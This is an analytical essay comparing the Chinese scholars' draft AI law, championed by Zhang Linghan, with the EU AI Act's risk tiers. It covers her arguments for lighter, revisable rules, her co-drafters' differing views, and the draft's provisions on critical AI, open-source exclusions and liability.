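# Zhang Linghan's objection to China adopting the EU AI Act's risk tiers

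## The EU's risk tiers and China's plan for an AI law

On 16 March 2024, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, and six co-drafters published a proposal for a national AI statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), or the scholars' draft, is an academic proposal and has never been an official bill. The European Union had just settled on a law that sorts AI into four risk tiers, each with its own obligations. Zhang's group chose not to copy these tiers. It proposed special duties for a single class, critical AI, and put the growth of the industry first.

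### How the EU AI Act sorts AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, three days before Zhang's group published its own. The Council of member states followed on 21 May, according to European Sources Online (2024). In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers states the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

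Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Providers need not be European, so the Act covers a Chinese company that sells an AI system in the EU. The Act does not cover military or national-security systems, or systems built solely for scientific research.

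The top tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5. The adopted text, archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), lists eight. One is social scoring, in which a system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits. The ban applies only where the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for abduction victims, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve these uses, though in an emergency police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The EU has since added a ninth prohibition, on apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which the European Commission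 says applies from December 2026.

Article 6 offers two routes into the high-risk tier. One runs through product safety law: an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside body to check it before sale. AI in surgical robots is a case of this kind. The other route is a list. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* covers eight areas:

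- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, because the annex lists particular uses within each. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that score a person's creditworthiness but not systems that detect financial fraud. A listed system is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it before the system goes on sale and must register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

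The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include, for example, software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. Such software will usually profile people as well, since profiling includes any automated processing of personal data to predict how someone will perform at work. Its provider is therefore unlikely to qualify for the exemption and must do roughly the following under Articles 9 to 20, which Chinese readers can consult in Ding Xiaodong's translation, *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024).

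Before the sale, the company sets up a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, and tests the software against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must examine them for bias. It also writes technical documentation, builds in automatic logging, and gives the employer instructions that state how accurate the software is and where it fails. The design must let a human overseer disregard a result or stop the system. The software must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

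Article 16 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to have a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the requirements. The provider must then sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods, and register the system. It must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months. If the software later turns out to break the rules, the provider must correct, withdraw or recall it. These duties don't apply yet, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

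A common worry about risk tiers is that they become fixed, so how easily the EU can change its list of high-risk uses matters to the dispute. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove uses. To add a ninth area, the EU would have to amend the Act itself, as it did to add the ninth prohibition.

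The third tier requires disclosure, and chatbots are the standard example. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that they did so. They must also disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

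Everything else is minimal risk, including spam filters and AI in video games. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI now in use in the EU falls into this tier. The tier has almost no rules. The Commission describes it as having none, but the 2024 text required providers and deployers of any AI system to make sure their staff understood it.

The "four tiers" are a convenient summary of categories that can overlap. Because they apply mostly to uses, one technology can fall into several of them. Emotion recognition is prohibited in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. Elsewhere it is high-risk under Annex III, and a deployer must also tell the people exposed to it that the system is running.

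Risk tiers are hard to apply to a model that isn't built for a particular use. The Act calls these general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The usual term in Chinese debates is foundation model. The Parliament and the Council added separate rules for these models during the negotiations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

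The line between the two groups depends partly on how much computation a model's training took. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and hence systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can move the threshold as the technology changes. This part of the Act uses computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for possible harm, whereas Annex III lists uses. Ebers considers the general-purpose category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. He favours risk-based regulation in general, though his paper was supported by a technology industry association, which has its own reasons to want lighter rules for models.

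### What China had by March 2024

China had regulated AI one application at a time and had no statute for AI as a whole. One set of rules covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or goods a person sees. Another covered deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for techniques that generate or alter images, sound, video and text. A third, on generative AI services such as chatbots, took effect on 15 August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release and after substantial revision of the first draft.

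Each set of Chinese rules covered a fairly narrow group of services or technical components, as the lawyer Hunter Dorwart observed that August in Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of Stanford's DigiChina project. The European method was very different. The EU covers deep fakes in part of one article of a general law, while China wrote a separate regulation for the technology behind them. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, thought that China's registry of algorithms and its security reviews for certain generative products already gave the government strong regulatory tools.

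In Webster and Zhou's forum, contributors suggested that a comprehensive AI law could address gaps between the existing rules. Qiheng Chen noted that the generative AI measures use "service provider" for both the company that develops a model and the company that builds a product on it. A general law could divide the responsibility between them. Mingli Shi was more concerned about many agencies claiming the same authority, which Chinese writers describe as nine dragons governing the water. This had already happened in data protection. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gave the Cyberspace Administration of China the task of coordination, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others all kept some authority. Shi doubted that a new AI office would do better unless the law gave it real powers and reduced those of competing agencies.

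In May 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards an AI law and included one in its legislative work plan for the year. Graham Webster, who introduced the forum, took this as a sign of more holistic thinking about AI. He also warned that a law's future is still uncertain when the Chinese government announces that it will draft one. The law's contents were undecided, and academics began to propose what it should say. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) was first, with the CASS model law in August 2023. Zhang's group followed seven months later.

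### Scholars' drafts and the seven drafters

Proposals like these are an ordinary part of Chinese lawmaking. The state-run Global Times, reporting the launch of the scholars' draft, said that academics provide two or three versions before an important law passes. Sometimes their work is used directly in the official process, and its influence is visible when the National People's Congress, the legislature, publishes a draft for public comment. A ministry or legislative office that has to write a bill on a new technology can use as much or as little of the scholars' structure, definitions and arguments as it likes.

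The final law often takes little from scholars' drafts. One reason is that two or three rival drafts cannot all become law. Another is that a draft can become outdated before the government acts on it, as happened with the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Webster and Zhou's forum, a government office asked the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua and a team to work on the subject, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled until the late 2010s, by which time technology and law had changed so much that the draft no longer fitted. The statute that took effect in 2021 contains little of it, even though the government had asked for the draft. An AI draft risks becoming outdated sooner, because the technology changes faster than the handling of personal data did after 2005.

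The scholars' draft is therefore evidence of what a group of well-placed lawyers wanted, but only weak evidence of what Chinese law will be. Its English translation opens by describing it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law" that had circulated among legal scholars, which can give the impression that the text is official. Zhang herself claimed less, telling the Global Times that she believed the draft provided directions for future legislation.

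Well-placed they were. The seven members of the drafting group, in the order in which Zhang and colleagues give them, were:

| Drafter | Position | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Linghan | Professor | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Yang Jianjun | Professor | Northwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Cheng Ying | Senior engineer | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
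| Zhao Jingwu | Associate professor | Beihang University |
| Han Xuzhi | Associate professor | East China University of Political Science and Law |
| Zheng Zhifeng | Professor | Southwest University of Political Science and Law |
| Xu Xiaoben | Associate professor | Zhongnan University of Economics and Law |

Six of them worked at universities. Cheng's academy is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so at least one member of the group was close to the part of the government that promotes the industry. According to the Global Times, all seven institutions had sent people with experience of legislative work. The newspaper called Zhang "one of the leading scholars" of the draft, and her name comes first on it. That makes her its most prominent advocate, but seven people wrote it, and there is no public record of who wrote which article.

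Cheng compared the draft with the EU's tiers for the Global Times at the launch. Cheng said the EU had four levels of risk, with prohibitions and a high-risk class covering eight application areas, while the Chinese proposal regulated only "key AI" (critical AI, in the terms used above) and kept even that class limited. This description of the European law is fair, but it omits the regulated products that enter the high-risk tier by the other route and the rules for general-purpose models, where the EU also singles out one class of especially important AI for extra duties.

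## Zhang's argument against copying the EU, and her role at the UN

At the launch, Cheng criticised the EU more openly than Zhang did two months later in her essay on the draft. The essay mentions the EU AI Act once, as the world's first law on AI systems, and does not discuss its tiers. Zhang wrote about what China needs, and her objection to copying the EU follows from her view of those needs.

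She gave that answer in a journal article on what kind of AI law China needs, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (Zhang, 2024), and in her essay for a Beihang University journal's collection on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Six of the seven drafters wrote for the collection, and they did not agree with Zhang on everything.

Zhang's argument is roughly that China is behind the leader in AI, and that falling further behind would itself be dangerous. She also argues that nobody can predict how the technology will develop, so the rules must be easy to revise. In her view, China has its own regulatory experience and needs, so it should take from foreign law only what fits. She concludes that the statute should promote development, state general principles and closely supervise only a narrow class of AI.

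### The "leading chaser"

Zhang's essay calls China a "leading chaser" (领先的追赶者) in AI and the United States the front-runner. This is a little more confident than her view in November 2023, when she described China as still a follower in the Global Times interview *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus*.

She argues that a country in this position should give its AI law a chapter on promoting development, lighten the duties of companies that provide AI and leave them some room for error. She bases this on Premier Li Qiang's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Her footnote cites a *People's Daily* report on Li's meeting with German business representatives in June 2023, so the line comes from economic diplomacy rather than AI policy. Chinese policy documents usually treat development and security as two goals that the state must balance. But if slow development is itself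 a security problem, as Li's line implies, a rule that delays a new product harms both goals, and its supporters have more to prove.

By contrast, Yang Jianjun, second on the list of drafters, sees security as the precondition for AI's long-term development and thinks AI developers should first guard against attacks, illegal use and accidents.

China's being behind in AI does not by itself justify lighter rules, since the EU also trails the United States and still chose risk tiers. Zhang needs evidence that duties like the EU's would slow Chinese companies considerably, and she offers none in her essay. Cheng comes closer in an essay in the same collection. She cites research in which small and medium-sized AI companies in China generally knew little about the existing rules, and warns that treating all companies alike could give large ones an advantage. But this supports relief for small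 companies, which a law with risk tiers can also provide. Cheng notes that the EU AI Act makes it easier and cheaper for them to use regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

The premise would also stop being true if China caught up. In her article, Zhang asks for regulation that suits China's current stage of development, which leaves room for stricter rules later.

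### Rules that regulators can revise

Zhang thinks the AI industry's most prominent feature is its uncertain development. She wants the AI regulator to sort AI by its importance and possible harm, reassess the standards as technology, industries and uses change, and update its guidelines to match. She thinks this would avoid what Chinese writers call "one cut of the knife" (一刀切), a uniform rule that ignores differences between cases.

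Uncertainty is a reason for preparation as well as for lighter rules. Since some risks will come as a surprise, Zhang wants regulators to monitor AI, issue warnings, grade incidents by severity and rehearse their emergency plans.

This would give regulators more freedom than the European Commission, which can revise the list of high-risk uses but not the grading standards. In June 2026, the EU had to amend the Act just to postpone the high-risk duties, according to a compliance report from East China University of Political Science and Law (2026). Zhang could cite this as a sign that the EU fixes too much in legislation. A defender of the EU could reply that it changed the dates in time.

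When the rules are easy to revise, companies cannot be sure how the regulator will class their products next year. The CASS team worried about unclear grading standards for this reason and preferred a negative list.

Zhao Jingwu, one of Zhang's co-drafters, doubted the premise. Writing with the computer scientist Zhou Ruijue, Zhao argued that the risks had become more stable and easier to classify. They said that even the more powerful products, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers imagined. If they were right, lawmakers could write a detailed statute now and would have less need to keep revising it.

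### What to borrow from abroad

According to Zhang's article, a Chinese AI law should respond to the country's distinctive conditions, draw on the lessons of its internet legislation, and make reasonable use of foreign law and international rules. China could therefore borrow from foreign law but should not copy it wholesale.

Language is her most concrete example of a distinctive condition. In the 2023 interview, she said that models such as ChatGPT and Claude work in English and translate when users write in another language, which can distort the meaning. A Chinese chatbot also has to handle ambiguity, sarcasm and slang that may be insulting. She concluded that a model's risks vary with its users' language.

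That is a good reason for China to write its own tests and content standards, but a weaker reason to reject the EU's categories. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants does much the same harm whether it operates in Chinese or German, and legislators in China or Germany could classify it as high-risk.

The co-drafters were willing to borrow a good deal from the EU. Yang wanted the law to prevent the use of AI for social scoring and for detecting people's emotions at work or in education, restrictions that resemble prohibitions in the EU's top tier. Yang also called the EU's strict control of facial recognition in public places a trend that Chinese lawmakers should watch closely. Another co-drafter, Han Xuzhi, proposed exempting personal and household uses of AI, citing a similar EU exemption.

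Han disagreed with the EU about where regulation should begin. Most of the EU's duties depend on someone putting a system on the market or into service. Han wanted Chinese law to reach further and cover the whole chain, including the development of AI meant for products, but to leave out pure research.

### General principles and a narrow class

From these premises, Zhang argues for a law that would promote development and follow what her article calls a "general principles" style (总则式). The term recalls the general part of a legal code, which states purposes, principles and common rules and leaves the details to more specific provisions. Cheng recommended keeping the law's provisions broad, or "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细), with separate laws for each industry to settle matters such as road tests for self-driving cars and liability for medical AI.

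Zhang would limit close supervision to critical AI. She argues that this would let ordinary developers and providers innovate while the state concentrates on the systems that matter most. The EU's high-risk tier has a similar purpose, but Zhang and the EU differ over how large the class should be and what the law should do for companies outside it. Zhang wants the statute to help those companies with computing power, data and research support, and to reduce their legal liability.

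Zhang wants to lighten providers' duties, but she also puts ethics review first among the law's basic principles and says that innovation must not come at the expense of individual rights. Users would have rights to equality, information and privacy, and a right to refuse. Developers would have to build special functions for people who struggle with digital technology. Her essay does not say which should give way when these protections conflict with lighter duties for providers.

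### Testing Cheng's comparison

Cheng also told the Global Times at the March launch that China and the EU differ in values, cultural norms, regulatory systems and industry, and that the EU had departed from industrial practice in favour of comprehensive and strict government regulation. The scholars' draft covered the use of data, the ownership of intellectual property and specific industry applications, which Cheng said the EU AI Act did not address.

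This last claim is wrong as stated. Article 53 sets copyright duties for general-purpose models, the high-risk rules cover training data, and Annex III lists specific applications. Cheng's co-drafter Zheng Zhifeng wrote in the Beihang collection that the Act has clear provisions on data and data governance.

Cheng's own essay of May 2024 also contradicts the claim. In it, Cheng cites an EU rule that lets companies in a sandbox train AI on personal data lawfully collected for other purposes, without the users' consent. The rule, Article 59, is narrower than Cheng's summary because it covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy and transport, but it does regulate the use of data.

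A more charitable reading is that the EU does address these subjects but does not give developers what Cheng wanted. The Act requires model providers to respect copyright, but it does not relax copyright for them or specify who owns what an AI system produces. According to Cheng's essay, research in China had found that most domestic models were trained on foreign open-source datasets, while copyright made commercial data and the academic database CNKI largely unavailable. Cheng therefore wanted Chinese law to treat more training as fair use, which permits copying without the owner's consent. Cheng could have expressed this policy disagreement with the EU without saying that the Act ignores the subject.

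Two months after calling the EU AI Act comprehensively strict, Cheng describes it in the essay as a graded framework in which less risk means fewer constraints and most duties apply only to high-risk AI. Cheng compares it with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which, in Cheng's account, required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. Cheng uses both examples to argue that China should define "high-risk AI" and "foundation models" and relieve companies whose AI poses little risk. The essay is probably a better guide to Cheng's thinking than the March remarks, which Cheng made to a newspaper on the day of a launch. In the essay, Cheng accepts the principle of grading by risk but objects to burdens that are too broad.

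Cheng also told the Global Times that the EU was using its law to gain "negotiation capital". This referred to the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to shape business and law far beyond Europe. The East China University report was written to help Chinese exporters work out which of the Act's rules apply to their products. But the Act's reach can also be a reason for China to adopt similar categories. If China graded AI differently, a company selling in both markets would have to classify its products twice, which Cheng did not mention.

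### From one law to "small, fast and targeted" rules

China did not pass an AI law in 2024, and in May 2025 the State Council's annual plan no longer mentioned preparing a draft. Zhang responded with essays in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*. According to Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), she argued that China's approach was evolving and had not stalled. She suggested that lawmakers could add AI to laws already under revision, for example by covering assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, issue "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, and eventually build toward comprehensive legislation.

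As the lead author of a draft AI law, Zhang had an obvious interest in this reading of the plan. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author calls her a close friend, credits her with an active part in China's consultations on AI regulation. Her view was also close to what officials were saying. MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports that Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the national legislature, told a forum that he saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. In another MLex report, an official named Wang uses the same slogan as Zhang, recommending "small, flexible, and fast" lawmaking in contrast to the EU's comprehensive law.

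In 2024 Zhang argued that the law should exempt free, open-source AI. In May 2025 she and He Jiaxin, a colleague at her university, proposed strict conditions for such an exemption, according to Concordia AI's summary. Any attempt to make money from a model might disqualify it, and publishing its weights (the numbers that training produces) would not be enough to qualify. Developers would also have to disclose their data sources, publish risk assessments, monitor misuse and fix vulnerabilities. Concordia AI doubted that developers could do all of this, since they have little control over copies that others have downloaded.

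By April 2026 Zhang was presenting the piecemeal method as a Chinese contribution to global governance. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) goes through the rules in order: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content and, in 2026, AI companions and other systems that imitate human conversation. She finds that regulators respond to concrete problems, concentrate on how people use the technology, and build each new rule on earlier ones. She writes that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on the ability to respond, experiment and refine.

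Much of this fits her 2024 argument. The 2026 rules on AI companions address emotional dependence, among other problems, which supports her premise that AI would keep raising new issues and counts against Zhao's view that the risks had settled. Her 2024 article had already said that China should improve its system step by step. She still expects a higher-level law, describing the current method as part of a transition toward "a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". The journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that the State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation", which gives some support to that expectation.

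Other parts are less consistent with the 2026 article. In 2024 Zhang wanted regulators to prepare for risks that nobody could foresee, but in 2026 she praises rules that respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". The scholars' draft would place extra duties on foundation models above a certain level of capability, whatever their use, while in the 2026 article she favours rules based on applications. On this point she has moved closer to the EU's Annex III, which also lists uses.

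The article does not explain why China would still need a general law if small rules work well. Her 2024 essay suggests one reason, which is that she wanted companies that comply with the rules to receive some relief from administrative and criminal liability, and a ministry's interim measures cannot change criminal law. Zhou Hui of CASS similarly argued in the Beihang collection that the existing rules rank low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and how they can regulate it. Zhang's two positions are compatible if the small rules come first and a statute later does what they cannot. But she has changed the order, since in 2024 she proposed a full statute for immediate discussion.

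### The UN advisory body

In October 2023, before the scholars' draft appeared, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Zhang to his High-Level Advisory Body on AI. She told the Global Times the following month that the body had 39 members from 33 countries, including 20 women. She was one of two Chinese experts on it. Members served in a personal capacity, although the newspaper reported that she felt honoured to "represent China".

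In the same interview, Zhang said that the risks of AI could cross borders whether or not states cooperated, but that China, the United States and Europe had different industries and different experience of governing them. She therefore thought it best for them to cooperate where they already agreed. Her examples were the provisions in Biden's executive order on watermarking AI-generated content and on assessments that companies must carry out in advance, which resembled Chinese rules. She said it was too early to decide what an international regulator should look like, but that mechanisms within a UN framework were the most likely to build consensus.

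This view is consistent with her argument at home, since states can cooperate on watermarks without sorting AI into the same classes. But it offers little help where states disagree, as they did over US export controls on chips. Zhang predicted that the controls might briefly slow China's AI research but would push the country to speed up its own development. She did not suggest how the two governments might settle the dispute.

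The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not call for an international regulator with enforcement powers. The report is the joint work of all the members, so it is poor evidence of Zhang's own views. It concerns international institutions and does not recommend how China should grade AI in its own law. However, Zhang's May 2024 essay had described the scholars' draft as consistent with the UN's aim of "Governing AI for Humanity", which was already the title of the body's interim report.

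UN member states took up two of the final report's recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the month the report came out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The advisory body completed its assignment with the 2024 report. Zhang's April 2026 article still lists her as a member, but this describes a past appointment more than a current role.

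## What the scholars' draft would require

Zhang's essay describes a law that closely supervises a small class of AI and reduces the regulatory burden on everyone else. The draft that Zhang and colleagues published only partly fits this description. One of its nine chapters commits the state to helping the industry, but another places duties on every company that develops or provides AI, whatever its product does.

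Article 94 of the draft defines AI broadly, as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour, for example to predict, recommend, decide or generate content. Article 2 would apply the law to activities in mainland China and to activities elsewhere that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations in China. The EU AI Act applies outside the EU only in more specific situations, such as when people in the EU use a system's output.

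### Support for the industry

Articles 14 to 31 deal with promotion. Under Article 16, the state would allocate computing power and give small and medium-sized companies access to public computing platforms. If an operator could no longer run its computing facility, the authorities could put another operator in charge. Article 19 supports open-source platforms and encourages companies to publish source code and hardware designs. Article 21 has provincial governments build pools of public data for AI, and Article 29 offers research funding, tax credits and preference in government procurement.

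Most of these articles commit the state to "support" or "encourage" something, without setting an amount or a deadline. Ministries could base programmes on them, but a start-up could hardly sue for computing time.

But developers could rely directly on Article 24. It lets them train models on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use has a different purpose or function from the original, doesn't affect the data's normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner's interests. They must also mark the source conspicuously. In the Beihang collection, Cheng proposes almost the same rule and adds that it should not infringe an author's right to be named, which probably explains the marking requirement. The draft does not explain how a developer could mark the sources for a model trained on millions of works.

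Article 24 would not let copyright owners opt out of having their works used for training. EU law also allows companies to mine text and data without paying, but it lets owners opt out, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. The draft is more generous to developers on this point, although a court would still have to decide when training "unreasonably" harms an owner.

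### Duties on every developer and provider

Under Article 42, developers and providers must assess the security risks of any AI product or service before providing it. They must check for bias and discrimination, consider the effects on the public interest and individual rights, confirm that any ethics review followed the law, and judge whether their safeguards suit the level of risk. They must repeat the assessment after a significant change and keep the records for at least three years.

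A company selling a spam filter would have to assess it under the draft but not under the EU AI Act, which has no such requirement for minimal-risk AI. The extra work might be small, since the company could do the assessment itself and would not have to submit it. Article 41 also lets the company consider the size and probability of a risk, and the cost of dealing with it, when choosing countermeasures.

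Companies must keep logs, monitor their software for vulnerabilities, respond to security incidents at once and report major ones to the regulator (Articles 41 and 43). Providers must also act if they discover that a customer is using their service unlawfully, for example by restricting or ending the service, and must report it (Article 46). They must prevent false and harmful content (Article 47). They must put invisible identifiers in their products' content, and visible ones where the public might otherwise be misled (Article 48).

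If AI may significantly affect someone's rights, Article 35 entitles that person to an explanation. They may also reject a decision made solely by AI and have the provider redo it with human participation. Article 40 lets them sue if the provider refuses such a request or is slow to handle it.

### Critical AI

Article 50 defines critical AI as AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Other laws and regulations can add to the list. The draft gives no figure for foundation models, whereas the EU AI Act sets a computing threshold.

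The main differences between ordinary and critical AI are as follows:

| Subject | All AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release and after significant changes | Also at least once a year, with a report to the regulator (54) |
| Registration | Only where another law requires it | Within seven working days of the regulator's notice (53) |
| Organisation | No special requirement | A security management unit and a named person responsible, with public contact details (52) |
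| Incidents | Report major ones (43) | Prepare an emergency plan and report every incident (56) |
| Compensation for harm | The provider pays if it failed to meet its duties (85) | The provider pays unless it proves it was not at fault (85) |

The change in the last row could matter most to companies. A person harmed by a complex system rarely has access to its logs or training data, and so has difficulty proving what the provider did wrong. For critical AI, the provider would have to produce that evidence.

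Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that companies could develop critical AI without prior approval, and that the special duties would begin only once regulators had designated it. Articles 53 and 62 support this reading, since regulators identify critical AI and the deadline for registration runs from their notice. Article 51 fits less well because it requires developers to plan and build security measures together with the AI itself, which is impossible if they learn only after release that their product is critical. A cautious developer would have to guess in advance whether regulators will designate its product.

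### Regulators, pilots and general AI

Under Article 61, regulators would grade AI by importance as well as possible harm, so a system could rank high just because much of the economy relies on it. The EU's definition of risk does not include such reliance. The draft does not fix the number of grades and gives only critical AI its own set of duties.

Under the scholars' draft, State Council departments each supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59) and a national body coordinates them (Article 58), so there is no single regulator. The CASS model law proposes a national AI authority instead, as Wang and colleagues point out. Zhang's group thus left the old problem of overlapping agencies mostly to the coordinating body.

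Companies could test products in regulatory pilots under Article 66, with easier entry conditions, incentives or relief from liability. The draft leaves the length and rules of these pilots to be decided later.

Articles 69 to 77 cover nine special fields. Officials, judges and doctors may use AI decisions only as a reference, and self-driving cars need licences. Zheng Zhifeng, a co-drafter, wrote in the Beihang collection that this chapter should guide later laws on particular applications.

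The last of the nine fields is general AI. Article 77 requires its developers to ensure safety through "value alignment", meaning methods that make a system's behaviour match human values, and through other technical means. They must also assess its safety regularly and report the results. The draft does not explain how a regulator would check value alignment. The Chinese term for general AI can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, and Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields. Today's leading chatbots plausibly meet that definition, so Article 77 could apply to them as soon as it took effect.

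### Fines and leniency

Under Article 82, regulators first respond to an ordinary violation with a warning, an order to correct it and the confiscation of illegal income. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and regulators can shut the business down. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and temporarily bar them from senior posts. The EU AI Act's maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for most other violations.

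Article 93 lets regulators reduce or waive administrative penalties for a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts punishment. Developers and providers that admit guilt can get similar relief from criminal penalties. Because this relief is discretionary, a company could not count on it when deciding whether to release a product.

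### Han Xuzhi's reasons for the exclusions

Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the law, and leaves military AI to separate rules. Han Xuzhi, the co-drafter who wrote about the law's scope in the Beihang collection, gave reasons for each exclusion.

Han argued that if the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, which would hold back innovation. The exclusion for research would end once the work led to a product or service for other people. Han thought the law should focus on relationships where one side has much greater digital capability, and that the Civil Code could deal with what people do at home. Military users could not report to civilian regulators.

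Han argued for excluding open-source AI because its providers cannot effectively control what others do with a model after downloading it. Open source is also an important part of the AI industry, and Han expected that extra duties on those who give models away would damage it. The lack of control after release is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every later misuse, but a weaker reason to excuse them from testing a model before release, when they still have full control.

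Han proposed excluding the act of providing open-source AI for free, which is narrower than the draft's exclusion of "free and open-source AI" itself. Under Han's version, the law would clearly still apply to a company that built a paid product on a free model, while Article 95 is less clear on this point.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, so a company that sells it must document it, put it through a conformity assessment and register it before sale.

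Under the draft, the company must assess the tool for bias but does not have to show anyone the result before selling it. The draft requires more only if the software is critical AI. A discriminatory rejection arguably harms a person's dignity, so regulators could designate such tools under Article 50. But they could also reserve that category for more direct threats to life and freedom. The EU settled the question by naming recruitment in Annex III.

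The draft's protections also fit job applicants poorly. Article 37 prohibits employers from punishing or dismissing workers solely on the basis of AI and requires them to explain their use of AI when they sign a labour contract, but a rejected applicant never signs one. Article 32 requires equal treatment of "users", but the user of this software is the employer. The article's list of grounds for discrimination includes gender, age and ethnicity but not disability.

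An applicant could still use Article 35, since it protects anyone whose rights the software may significantly affect. But the request for an explanation or a new decision would go to the software company, which may know nothing about the job. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the employer. The draft therefore requires less than the Act before the sale. After the sale, it gives applicants a broader right but directs them to the wrong company.

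### A very large open-weight model

If one of the world's largest models has weights that anyone can download for free, it could be critical AI under Article 50, which covers foundation models above a certain size. But if it counts as free and open-source AI, Article 95 excludes it from the whole law. The draft does not state which article prevails.

Read literally, Article 95 prevails because it begins by stating that the law does not apply. The developer would then have no duty to assess the model, report incidents or work on value alignment, however capable the model. A smaller company that charged for a much weaker model would have all the ordinary duties.

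Article 90 makes the literal reading less certain. It requires the provider of a foundation model to share liability if the provider failed to act when it knew, or should have known, that others were using the model illegally, but it exempts open-source models. This exemption would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded all open-source models. Perhaps Article 95 covers only AI that is free of charge, while Article 90 also protects companies that earn money from open-source models. Han's narrower version of the exclusion could also explain the exemption, because liability for products built on an open model would still need a rule. Han linked the two exemptions but did not explain how they fit together.

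The draft doesn't define "open-source" either, so it is unclear whether publishing the weights is enough to qualify. If the developer also sold access to the model through its website, the paid service would presumably be subject to the law while the download was not.

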